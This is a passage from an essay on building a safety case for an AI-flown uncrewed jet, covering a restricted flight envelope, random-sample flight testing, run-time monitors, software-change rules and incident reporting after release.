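The first clearance should cover a small operating envelope. An uncrewed jet might at first fly practice intercepts over an empty sea range, between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, at up to 5 g, against one opponent and without live weapons. The envelope should also include which sensors must be working and how old their data may be. If the jet leaves the envelope, conventional software takes over and flies it home.

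Within the envelope, the team would measure the gap between simulation and flight. It could pick 59 test conditions at random, fly each with the policy frozen, and record how far the aircraft's behaviour differs from the simulator's prediction. If 5 per cent of the envelope had a gap larger than some value, the chance that 59 random flights would all miss that part is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

If a team measures the gap between simulation and real flight in 59 conditions drawn at random from the flight envelope, it can be 95 per cent confident that the largest gap it measured will not be exceeded in at least 95 per cent of the envelope. Covering 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 conditions. The missile-evasion tests on the X-62A suggest that a flight test programme could fly either number of conditions.

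Between flown points, the team has to assume something about how quickly the gap can change. Suppose the load factor overshoots the simulator's prediction by 0.2 g at 350 knots and 0.3 g at 450, and engineers believe that the error changes by no more than 0.002 g per knot. The worst it can be in between is

(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.002 × 100) / 2 = 0.35 g

at 425 knots. The assumption would fail if the flight control software switched to different settings at 400 knots. Independent models can help here. If a second simulator, built by other people from other data, disagrees sharply with the first at some speed, the team should fly there instead of interpolating.

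A run-time monitor reduces the flight testing needed the most. If the monitor has to act once in 100 hours and fails once in 1,000 times, the aircraft is lost once in 100,000 hours. Testers could demonstrate the first rate by flying 300 hours without the monitor having to act, and the second by deliberately triggering 3,000 recoveries, all of them successful. The Auto GCAS testers managed about 16 recoveries a flight, so 3,000 would take about 185 flights at that pace. Together, the two tests would take well under 1,000 hours of flying instead of 300,000.

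The saving applies only to hazards that the monitor can detect, and only if the deliberate recoveries resemble the situations in which the agent will need recovery. The agent and monitor must also fail independently. If a loss of GPS makes both fail at once, multiplying their failure rates gives far too low a probability of joint failure. The monitor's flight model needs checking against flight data too.

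The safety case also needs rules for software changes, agreed before any change is urgent. A new policy could first run on recorded observations from earlier flights, so that engineers can compare its commands with the old policy's. It would then repeat the full set of simulated tests, including every situation that caused trouble before, and fly in a new random sample of conditions from the flight envelope. A change to the training rewards might require all 59 conditions again. If the team changed only the format of a log file and the weights stayed the same, a few ground tests might be enough.

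After release, the aircraft should keep reporting how often the monitor intervenes, how far each flight departs from the simulator's prediction, and every near miss. These events are common enough to reveal a problem before an aircraft is lost. If testing suggested two interventions per 100 hours, ten or more in the first 200 hours of service would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. After such a result, the air force should shrink the envelope or go back to the previous version until it knows the cause. The incident repository in the Senate draft would let other programmes learn from such cases.

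As the evidence accumulates, the agent can be cleared first to fly over an empty range, then to fly near crewed aircraft, and later to release weapons with a person's approval. The evidence that it is ready for combat will remain weaker, because the random sample comes from conditions the team could describe, and an enemy will look for others.

The rules for software changes will be hardest to follow in wartime. If an enemy finds a weakness in a policy, commanders will want a retrained one the next day, long before anyone could fly 59 conditions. Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. A good safety case would establish in peacetime which tests a commander may skip in that situation, which tests are always required, and how much smaller the envelope must be until the skipped tests are done.
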